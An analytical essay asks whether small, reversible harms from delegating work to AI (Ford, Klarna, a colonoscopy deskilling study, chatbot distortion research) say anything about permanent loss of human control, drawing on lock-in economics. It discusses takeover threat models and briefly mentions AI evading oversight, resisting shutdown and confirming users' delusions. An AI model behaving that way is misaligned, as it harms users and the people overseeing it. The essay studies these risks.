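# Do Mild, Reversible AI Harms Tell Us Whether Society Could Lose Control for Good?

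## The argument that today's AI harms say little about permanent loss of control

People and organisations are handing a growing share of their work and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers fear that this could leave people with little say over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system ever seizes power. They call this hypothesis gradual disempowerment. The harms from handing work to AI have so far been mostly small and local, and many look reversible. People disagree about whether that record is reassuring, and one argument is that it provides very little evidence about whether humans could permanently lose influence.

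Ford Motor Company's use of AI tools for vehicle quality control is an example of a mild, reversible harm. Charles Poon, the vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters in June 2026 that Ford had mistakenly thought that giving the software its design requirements would yield a good product (Quartz, 2026). Many of Ford's most experienced engineers had left before they could pass on what they knew, and without that knowledge the tools amplified weak inputs instead of catching design flaws (Stan, 2026). Over three years, the company hired 350 veteran engineers, who trained junior staff and reprogrammed the tools that did not work (Fortune, 2026). In June 2026, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands for initial quality in a ranking by JD Power, a market research firm, for the first time in 16 years.

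Some of the headlines simplified the story a little. Only some of the 350 were returning employees; others came from suppliers or were promoted from within Ford. The car news site Motor1 notes that Ford set a record for recalls in 2025, well into the three years of hiring, although recalls can concern cars built long before. Most of the causal account also comes from one executive, speaking after a good result. Still, it is plausible that Ford gave a job to software, quality suffered, and the company paid to get human expertise back.

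Other firms have made similar reversals. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the payments company Klarna resumed hiring people after its AI-first approach led to "lower quality". ITPro reports in *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs after launching a chatbot, but calls increased and the bank reversed the redundancies within weeks.

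A whole society might find it harder to reverse course than a single company does. Ford could go back because the people it needed were still around, some of them at its own suppliers. That might not have been true if every car maker and supplier had made the same choice in the same decade.

Delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person would otherwise have handled. Dependence means that doing without AI has become hard because skills, staff or alternatives have shrunk. Ford delegated quality checks and had become somewhat dependent on AI by the time it needed three years of hiring to fix the problems. A feedback loop is a chain of effects that strengthens or weakens the change that started it. At a firm like Ford, a strengthening loop could form if the tools do the routine checks, so junior engineers get less practice, fewer of them become experts, and the firm relies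 on the tools more. A weakening loop could also form if poor quality drives customers away and the firm brings people back. Field evidence means observations of AI systems in real use, such as the three corporate reversals, rather than laboratory tests, models or forecasts.

### Gradual disempowerment

The hypothesis got its name from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They build their case on six claims:

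1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, currently produce outcomes that suit people fairly well. Nothing about these systems makes that automatic.
2. Two things keep the systems on track. People steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also rely on human labour and thought, which ties their success to human welfare (the "implicit" part of their alignment with people).
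3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do, which would widen the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can aggravate trouble in the rest. Economic power, for instance, can buy influence over regulation, which can bring more economic power.
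6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. Even feeding and protecting themselves might become impossible.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the process. Decision-makers at every level would face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resisted would lose out to those who did not, so the end result could come about without anyone wanting it. For example, a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to make sure its citizens have a voice. Kulveit and colleagues concede that states and economies have done terrible things to people before, and have changed radically within a few years. But those systems still depended on people, who therefore kept some influence over them, and a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually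 collapsed. Widespread replacement of people by AI could remove that protection.

The more familiar account of AI catastrophe places the danger in the AI system itself. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) present this account in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that treats advanced AI as an extinction threat. They argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at everything) would very likely pursue its own goals, and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones.

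On the gradual account, people could lose control of the future even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made this point in an August 2025 interview with Wilbin. He estimated a 70 to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. This is one researcher's judgement, and a high one, but it shows that proponents of the gradual account do not regard a gradual loss of control as mild.

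Gradual disempowerment seems to be the kind of AI catastrophe we should be able to learn the most about from everyday experience, because a slow transfer of roles from people to AI should leave evidence throughout the economy years in advance. If a superintelligence instead turned on people without warning, there might be no sign of it in earlier records from places like customer service departments.

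Press coverage tends to take that for granted. On 19 October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced the gradual disempowerment hypothesis to a general audience, starting from the digital assistants that Meta, Google and OpenAI keep releasing. One researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem". Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates robots in the workplace, put it at "the very top of my list" and said that many people feel powerless because fixing it would take an effort from the whole of society.

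A day later, Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, summarised the CBS report and added everyday examples. Students let ChatGPT do their homework, people who ask an AI to plan everything are mocked as "meat proxies", and hikers were stranded on a dangerous mountain after following an AI's plan. The article presents these as early signs of the larger process, and they may be. But the hikers can plan their next trip differently, and it would take much more argument to show from such cases that a whole society could become unable to change course.

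### The argument in four premises

The case against reading much into such examples goes like this:

1. The harms observed so far from delegation to AI are mild and reversible.
2. Competition from humans keeps those harms bounded. While people can still do the same work well enough to replace AI, a system that does it badly can lose the job to them.
3. A structural catastrophe, meaning a permanent and society-wide loss of human influence, would need much more capable AI systems, and feedback loops that run through the whole economy.
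4. Observations made without those conditions cannot show how things go once the conditions hold.

Therefore, field evidence may understate the risk of a structural catastrophe, or mislead about its shape.

Premise 1 is an ordinary empirical claim, and the corporate reversals are consistent with it. But they are a skewed sample, because the news covers firms that publicly change course and misses those that have quietly become dependent on AI and never tried to go back. The reversals therefore show that a firm can recover, but not how often firms do or how many could at once. One firm's ability to reverse course by rehiring is also at best indirect evidence about the catastrophe in question, which involves lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.

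Most of the argument's force comes from premise 2, which explains premise 1 in a way that makes it less reassuring. Ford brought veterans back because they could do something the tools could not. Had the tools been better and cheaper than the veterans, Ford would have had no commercial reason to hire anyone. The reversals at Ford, Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank all began with delegation that failed by the firm's own standards. Gradual disempowerment would consist mostly of delegation that succeeds by those standards, one firm or ministry at a time, while reducing people's collective influence, so there would be no poor performance to prompt a reversal.

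The support for premise 3 is more mixed than it looks. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-term autonomous planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so the gap may be closing. But most of these capabilities describe an AI that breaks free of its operators. Gradual disempowerment requires machines that outcompete people in almost all of society's functions, including companionship and decision-making, but they need not hide their actions or resist shutdown. It might therefore become possible at a different time.

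Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process requires no sudden jump in capability. "Much more capable" therefore has to mean a level that AI could reach through many small steps, and the conditions in premise 3 would then be met gradually, perhaps in software or customer support long before nursing or government. If so, there is no clear date when field evidence starts to be useful, and some parts of the economy might already be worth watching.

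Premise 4 is too strong. We can often learn about one set of conditions from observations made under another, if we understand the mechanism connecting them. Someone who has walked across a frozen lake every day in January would learn almost nothing about April ice from fifty more January crossings, but could learn about it from a thermometer and some knowledge of how ice melts. The defensible version of the premise is that mild harms alone cannot show what happens under the missing conditions. That version still rules out reassurance based only on things having been fine so far, but it allows field evidence about the mechanism, such as whether firms keep the staff they would need to reverse course.

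Even if all four premises are true, the argument shows only that today's evidence doesn't tell us what more capable AI would do. Things might turn out better or worse than the present record suggests, which is why the conclusion contains the word "may". Anyone who claims that the evidence *does* understate the danger needs a separate reason to think that matters get worse once the conditions hold. Kulveit and colleagues offer one in their third claim, that influence fades as reliance on people fades. They also remark that the value of this reliance is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence". For the same reason, there is no direct evidence for the third claim, so it has to rest largely on reasoning about incentives.

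### Two ways for the evidence to mislead

The conclusion combines two different errors. One is understating the risk, which means expecting too small a loss or too low a chance of one. The other is being misled about the risk's shape, which means being wrong about when the loss comes, how suddenly, and whether anyone can reverse it along the way.

A forecast can be wrong about how much harm occurs or about whether people can reverse it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that botched delegation to AI causes a country one unit of harm a year and that firms repair most of it. A forecaster extends the trend and expects three units a year in twenty years' time. In one future, harm climbs steadily to thirty units a year but stays reversible throughout. The forecaster badly underestimated the amount but was roughly right that harm would grow steadily and remain repairable. In another future, harm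 rises as slowly as the forecaster expected for nineteen years, and in the twentieth the country loses the ability to go back, so even a modest loss becomes permanent. The yearly figures matched the forecast almost to the end, but the forecaster was wrong from the start to expect that harm would remain repairable.

Someone who underestimates only the size of future harms should do more of what already works, and will see increasingly clear signs that more is needed. Being wrong about their shape, meaning whether they grow steadily and stay fixable, undermines the strategy itself. Waiting for harms to become serious and then fixing them is sensible if they do both, but it fails if they become serious only after they can no longer be reversed. Calling the process "gradual" does not rule out this second error, because the word describes how roles pass from people to machines, and people's influence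 may not decline at the same even pace.

The same mild harms therefore admit three readings:

- **Early stages.** The harms are the first steps of a structural catastrophe, and they look mild because every early step would.
- **An uninformative calm.** The conditions for a catastrophe are still missing, so the mildness of today's harms counts neither for it nor against it.
- **Real reassurance.** People have noticed failures and corrected them, and there is good reason to expect that they will go on doing so as AI improves.

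Work from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, supports the first reading. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) argue that gradual disempowerment is dangerous because "no single change appears catastrophic". They advise organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, which means keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux asks how people would know that they had begun to lose their agency. This question is a problem for the early-stages reading, because if every step towards losing control would look harmless, seeing such steps is little evidence that the process has begun.

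People who worry about gradual disempowerment sometimes switch between the first two readings, which are hard to reconcile. If Ford's quality problems count as an early symptom, then its recovery must also count as evidence that such harms can be reversed. If the recovery is uninformative because the tools were still too weak to outcompete engineers, then so are the quality problems. It would be more informative to know what happens to the junior staff the veterans trained, and whether Ford still has people who could do the work without the tools after those veterans retire.

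## What counts as recoverable and what counts as lock-in

Ford recovered from its mistake because it wanted to and because the engineers it needed were available. If it had lacked either the will or the engineers, the harm might have lasted. Whether a harm is reversible therefore depends on who would have to act and whether they are willing and able to do so.

In everyday speech, lock-in means a state that nobody can leave. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term similarly in *The Precipice*, for when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) avoids this kind of definition because it requires judging who is able to change what. Suppose people build AI systems that oppose a certain change and put them in charge. The systems would have the power to make the change but would never choose to, so it is unclear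 whether the change counts as possible.

Their own definition is about uncertainty instead. A feature of the world locks in at a given time if:

- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run; and
- after that time, there is much less uncertainty, because far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability.

For Finnveden and colleagues, the uncertainty in question is that of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and treats only effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather, as random. Lock-in could therefore happen without anyone alive noticing. Their examples of lock-in include human extinction and a future in which independent groups settle space in different directions, after which nobody can ever coordinate them all again.

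The philosopher William MacAskill considers this the best definition he knows of, but prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", the title of a 2025 Forethought paper. Path dependence means that earlier events constrain which later outcomes are possible or likely. For MacAskill, the effects that matter could easily not have occurred, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how good the future is.

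MacAskill objects to the word "lock-in" mainly because it implies that no one can get out. In some of the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course at any time but never do. The word also implies that things stop changing. Yet whether the United States or China dominates the world after superintelligence arrives might matter for the very long run, even if the winner's system of government later changes dramatically. He adds that there is no clear line between lock-in and ordinary path dependence, because nobody has specified how much uncertainty is "notable".

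Neither account requires a locked-in outcome to be bad. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to lock in some basic human rights, for example. They admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to impose one person's ideas from the view of a society that has thought hard and is unlikely to change its mind. The feature at stake in gradual disempowerment is how much influence people have over the economy, culture and the state, which could lock in at a low or high level.

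Lock-in is about which futures remain likely, so it can happen before any serious harm is visible. Similarly, an aircraft crossing an ocean passes a point after which it no longer has enough fuel to turn back. Passengers can't tell from the smoothness of the flight that the plane has passed this point, and no harm results if the destination airport is open.

### Who could go back, and whether they would

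An outcome is individually reversible if one user or firm can go back with bearable losses, and collectively reversible if everyone can do so together. An outcome can be reversible in one sense but not the other. Ford's choice was individually reversible, but the same choice by the whole industry might not have been collectively reversible.

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is the opposite case. According to Puffert's *Path Dependence*, George Stephenson took the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from primitive coal tramways near Newcastle. Over half of the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge. A single railway that widened its track would cut itself off from its neighbours. All the railways could in principle change together, if they could agree to it and pay for it.

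It also matters whether anyone is likely to act. Suppose a country's citizens could vote to take decisions back from AI systems, but relied on those same systems for advice about how to vote. They might keep the option forever without using it. An engineer or a lawyer would call the arrangement reversible, though the well-informed observer might already see that nobody will reverse it. MacAskill describes a more extreme version, in which a dictator designs the next generation of AI systems, and perhaps of people, to endorse the regime. Such a dictator would not need to watch the population for signs of rebellion.

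Having little influence now is also different from having little chance of regaining it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses separate symbols for the two. *H* is how much meaningful influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Q* is the probability that people will keep or regain their influence, given that some hazardous process involving AI is under way. The probability of permanent loss, given that process, is then 1 − *Q*.

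A country under foreign occupation may have a low *H* and a high *Q* if its allies are winning the war. A society that still makes its own decisions but is losing the skills and institutions it needs to keep doing so may have a high *H* and a low *Q*. Someone who looked only at present influence would mistakenly worry about the occupied country instead of the second society. The second society could also be healthy and rich. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that permanent disempowerment need not begin with a disaster or make people poorer.

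They offer no way to measure either quantity, and point out that a low *Q* is an estimate and does not prove that the loss has already happened. They also warn against inferring permanence from a failure to recover by some date. If a firm has not rebuilt its old team after five years, that shows only that five years were not enough. Showing that it never will requires explaining why every realistic way back has closed. Likewise, a quick recovery shows that there was a way back at the time, but not that it will stay open.

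### A model in which early leads can reverse but lock-in is certain

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur presents a simple model that makes the problem with early evidence precise. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time and make one permanent choice. Before anyone has used either technology, half of the adopters value A at 10 and B at 8. The other half value A at 8 and B at 10. The next adopter is always equally likely to be either type. Each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for later adopters, perhaps because its makers learn from experience.

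Let *a* be the number of people who have chosen A so far, and *b* the number who have chosen B. Someone who naturally prefers B will nevertheless choose A if

8 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*, which means *a* − *b* > 20.

The same holds the other way round. Once either technology leads by more than 20, everyone chooses it, so its lead can only grow.

Until then, all adopters follow their own tastes, and the lead moves up or down by one with equal probability. The online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats this as a random walk that ends when the lead reaches 21 on either side. The walk is certain to end, and by a standard formula it takes 21 × 21 = 441 adopters on average.

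Before that, leads can reverse. If A is ahead by 10, B still has about a 26% chance of winning. If A is ahead by 20, B's chance is about 2%. Someone who watches only the first 100 adopters has about a 93% chance of seeing only leads that can still reverse. That person might reasonably report that no technology had become entrenched, but would be wrong to conclude that none would.

Nothing bad happens at the moment of lock-in either. Suppose it comes at the average time, after 231 people have chosen A and 210 have chosen B. Both technologies are now worth far more than they were at the start. The next adopter who naturally prefers B gets 31.1 from A and would have got 31.0 from B, so a payment of 0.2 would persuade them to choose B. After another hundred people have chosen A, it would take more than 10. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), a working-paper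 version, concludes that after lock-in small subsidies cannot revive the losing technology, but large ones can drive out the winner. So even in this model, lock-in is permanent only if nobody pays a large enough subsidy.

Arthur also considers a world in which popularity adds nothing to a technology's value, so adopters always follow their own tastes and the market shares drift towards half each. Until the lead passes 20 in the original model, the same sequence of adopters makes the same choices in both worlds. Even an observer with a complete record of those choices could not tell which world they were in. The observer would have to find out whether each adoption raises the value of the next. This is a small, exact case of the defensible version of premise 4, that we can learn about what comes later from evidence about the mechanism, but not from the outcomes so far.

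The model differs from AI adoption in several ways. Two products compete with each other, rather than machines with people, and adopters cannot wait, switch or plan ahead. Lock-in is certain only because a product's benefits grow without limit as more people adopt it. Arthur notes that if those benefits level off, the two products can share the market. The model shows that early leads can be reversible even when eventual lock-in is certain, but it does not show that AI adoption works this way.

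### The objection that costly, fixable lock-in is rare

Many economists doubt that markets often get stuck with bad choices. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three degrees of path dependence:

- **First-degree:** an early choice has lasting effects, but there is nothing to regret. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life and be none the worse for it.
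- **Second-degree:** the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known that when they made it.
- **Third-degree:** the choice is inferior, and people had, or still have, a better option that they know about and could feasibly reach.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that first- and second-degree cases are common. They argue that third-degree cases should be rare because anyone who knows of a feasible improvement can profit by bringing it about. The owner of a better technology can sell it at a loss to early adopters and raise the price later, much as a landowner might subsidise the first firms to move to a new district. If getting everyone to switch would cost more than they would gain from it, Liebowitz and Margolis do not count keeping the existing technology as a mistake.

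Their main example is home video, where the format most consumers preferred overtook one with an early lead. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Then VHS arrived with longer recording times, and by mid-1979 it was outselling Betamax by more than two to one.

Puffert replies that the interesting cases usually involve imperfect foresight, so people commit before they know which option is better. He adds that the three degrees leave out who wins and who loses, which can make path dependence matter even if the total gain is the same.

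The objection works fairly well for consumer products but poorly for a loss of human influence, because it assumes that the people who would gain from a reversal have the money and organisation to bring one about. If gradual disempowerment went as Kulveit and colleagues fear, people would be losing both. The objection also doesn't rule out second-degree cases. If people permanently lost their influence in a way nobody could have foreseen, Liebowitz and Margolis could truthfully say that no one had made an avoidable error. Early evidence is valuable partly because it can make such an error avoidable.

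### Keyboards, carbon and the stars

The QWERTY keyboard is probably the most famous supposed case of lock-in. Its designer arranged the keys partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming. As Puffert recounts, the economist Paul David argued that typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on QWERTY first, so offices bought QWERTY machines, which gave more people a reason to learn the layout. David believed the Dvorak layout of the 1930s was much better. Liebowitz and Margolis found that this belief rested on dubious experiments, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most.

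If we apply the definition by Finnveden and colleagues over decades rather than millions of years, QWERTY did lock in, because it was no longer uncertain which layout would dominate. But any typist can still learn another layout, and whatever harm QWERTY does is small. A choice can therefore be very persistent without being very bad or trapping any particular person.

Carbon lock-in is the tendency of economies built around fossil fuels to keep burning them, because their vehicles, fuel stations, power grids and skills suit one another. Some of this path may have been accidental. Arthur suggests that petrol cars gained a decisive edge over steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better, and that steam might have been preferable if engineers had developed it properly. Steam cars also burned fuel, so this explains the choice of engine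 better than the reliance on carbon. Liebowitz and Margolis object that similar claims about electric cars can't be tested, because nobody knows what a century of work on electric cars would have produced.

Carbon lock-in is also reversible in some respects and not in others. A driver with a charger nearby can switch to an electric car fairly easily, and a whole economy can replace its equipment over decades. But the carbon dioxide already in the air keeps warming the planet. This is an example of hysteresis, in which undoing a cause does not undo its effect. Whether a country counts as having recovered can therefore depend on whether we look at its power stations or its climate.

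The loss of celestial navigation (finding one's position from the stars) is closer to delegation to AI, because a machine made a human skill seem unnecessary. As satellite navigation (GPS) took over, the US Navy's university training programme stopped teaching the skill in 2000 and the Naval Academy removed it in 2006, according to Maritime Professional's *USN Cites Modern Threats to (again) Start Teaching Celestial Navigation*. The Maritime Executive's *US Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant* gives 1998 as the academy's date. Both dates may be right, because the full class and briefer lessons may have ended at different times. Associated Press' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* says the academy cut the full class nearly two decades before 2015, when it brought back brief lessons.

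The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and it helped the Naval Academy rebuild its programme. But the recovery was modest. Ocean Navigator reports that the new instruction was a three-hour segment of a broader navigation course and left out the core work of a celestial navigator.

So the Navy's 2015 decision showed only that it could restart lessons, not that it could sail a fleet without satellites. The Navy also relied on an institution that had not dropped the subject, as Ford relied partly on its suppliers. If every academy had dropped it for a working lifetime, the skill would still have existed in books, but there might have been nobody with the experience to teach it.

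### Decades or millions of years

Economic lock-in usually ends when something from outside disrupts it, such as a new invention that makes the old standard irrelevant or a competitor that finds a way around it. Political regimes have been vulnerable too. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues list foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology, and rebellion as past sources of instability.

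Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these sources of change. By AGI they mean AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. MacAskill explains how this might work if a single power dominated the world and wanted to preserve some constitution indefinitely:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
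2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, for instance by making all military and police robots obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no local accident can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time to check that the systems now in use, which have gone on learning, still have the goals they started with.

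The last step would be a little like being able to ask the American founders what they meant, rather than leaving later judges to work it out.

Finnveden and colleagues mainly make claims about feasibility, not likelihood. They think an institution of this kind could last for at least millions of years if most of the leading powers backed its creation and let it defend itself. They are confident that it could store its values without error and hold off challengers, but less sure that it could keep the goals of its AI systems from drifting, because they cannot rule out every possible cause of drift. MacAskill is more willing to discuss likelihood, and thinks it fairly likely that events in our lifetimes will have extremely persistent effects.

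Lock-in could also begin before anyone had the technology to complete it. MacAskill describes a government that uses ten years of security to secure itself for another twenty, then uses those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could then come while the government's power still looked temporary. Finnveden and colleagues likewise think that stability could build up gradually, with no sharp moment when lock-in happens.

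Past recoveries give us only limited reassurance about AI. People have escaped many bad standards and regimes, but they did so in a world where rulers died, rivals competed and inventors kept disrupting existing arrangements. If AI removed those conditions, past escapes would be a poor guide to whether people could escape again. Equally, the survival of an awkward keyboard layout for a century is hardly evidence that a civilisation could get stuck for a million years.

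Gradual disempowerment does not clearly belong to either category. MacAskill's constitution has an author who wants it to last, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone wanting it, in a world still full of competition. Those who warn of it therefore need to explain what would keep human influence low once it had fallen. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the world's values might stabilise by default if people stopped ageing, no major technologies were left to invent, and AI systems could pursue any goal equally well. But human influence might stay low even if the world never stabilised. Companies, governments and technologies could keep replacing one another without any of the new ones needing human labour or consent. How plausible this is depends on whether people could still offer anything that AI could not supply more cheaply.

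## What has been observed of delegation to AI and recovery from it

According to premise 1, the harms observed so far from delegation to AI are mild and reversible, which are two separate claims. Researchers can measure how bad a harm is by comparing people who use AI with people who don't, but to find out whether it is reversible, they have to check whether people get back what they lost once the AI is gone. They have done a fair amount of research on severity and very little on recovery.

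### Conversations that could lead people astray

A chatbot can cause harm within a single conversation by encouraging a false belief or a decision that the user later regrets. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the work at Anthropic. The other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

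They looked for three kinds of distortion:

- Reality distortion means that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In a severe case, the AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgement distortion means that the user hands moral judgements to the AI, for instance by asking whether a partner is abusive and accepting the verdict.
- Action distortion means that the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to express their own values, such as what to write to someone they love.

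A transcript rarely shows what someone believed or did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated the potential for distortion. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical help, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

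Severe potential was rare. It was most common for reality distortion, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer, but still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. Low rates can still affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry severe potential for reality distortion.

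They also looked for signs of harm that had already happened. In 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations (about 720), users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% (about 270) they had acted against their own values, often by sending a message that the AI had drafted. No conversation showed clear signs that a user's value judgements had been distorted. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not tell the chatbot.

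These two groups of users differed in how often they recognized that something had gone wrong. People who had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives often regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". They could write their own messages next time, although that might not repair the relationship. Most of those who had adopted a false belief went on believing it, even though some had lost money or fallen out with people as a result. They didn't know there was anything to reverse, and a reversal can't happen until someone wants it.

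A smaller group could hardly manage without the AI, and some of them asked it whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support were missing, estranged or rejected. These users would have to find someone else to turn to before they could do without AI.

Users did not generally object to the conversations that Sharma and colleagues found worrying. Among conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. The share was well below average for conversations in which users had acted against their values, but still above average for those in which they had adopted a false belief. People do not complain about a fault they like, so these ratings count against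 the expectation that complaints will correct bad delegation.

Developers also train AI systems on people's preferences, which could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. Using it to choose answers did not much change the rate of disempowering replies.

The only evidence here of a trend comes from the same kind of rated conversations. In a sample of more than 500,000, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the rise took several months, so the releases can't fully explain it. Users talked more about personal matters over the year, but the rates also rose within those topics. People may have become more willing to confide in an AI. Or, as the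 models made fewer plain mistakes, people may have sent less feedback about mistakes, leaving troubled conversations as a larger share of the rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right.

The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a user had recovered or got worse a week later. Their data also come from one company's product and cover individuals, not firms or governments.

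Sharma and colleagues distinguish what they measured from gradual disempowerment, which they describe as "more permanent, structural, and pervasive". They suggest the two could be connected, because people will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with AI systems that work alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects their human members' values less well, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it. But Sharma and colleagues also say that gradual disempowerment could happen without much distortion of this kind. People across a country could all think clearly and get exactly the help they wanted from AI, and still lose their collective influence. The low rates are therefore decent evidence that most conversations do little harm, but they don't measure gradual disempowerment.

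Sharma and colleagues do not count the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself. They give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go where they want using GPS. That is true as long as GPS works, and in 2015 the US Navy stopped assuming that it always would.

### Endoscopists on the days without AI

Several studies have tested what people can do when the AI is switched off. The best known is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

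In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen. From then on, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the tool was used, so the same doctors still did some without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

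The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), and the fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. If AI caused the whole fall, about a fifth of the patients whose adenomas the doctors would previously have found went home undiagnosed. That harm would be hard to call mild, even though the patients would notice nothing at the time.

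But AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of similar length. In an expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that this extra work might have been responsible. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to show whether it was.

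The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, whose change was small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

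*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published criticisms of the study. One is that two other measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the number of advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill. This objection is weaker for the first measure, because the average fell from 0.54 to 0.43, also a drop of about a fifth, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas stayed flat. So even if the doctors did lose skill, the additional adenomas they missed may have been mostly the less dangerous ones.

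Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI switched on, more than they found without AI in the same months but less than before the tool arrived. Budzyń and colleagues infer that some earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because they compared it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) uses invented scores to show how this could happen. If people's performance falls from 90 to 85 with AI and from 80 to 70 without it, the apparent benefit of AI grows from 10 to 15, although everyone is doing worse. A hospital that tracked only this gap would conclude that the AI was helping. However, busier clinics could also explain the 25.3%, since they would lower detection with and without AI.

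Nobody tested the Polish doctors after permanently removing the AI, which they were still using on other days. We therefore don't know whether their loss is reversible or permanent.

### A trial that removed the AI

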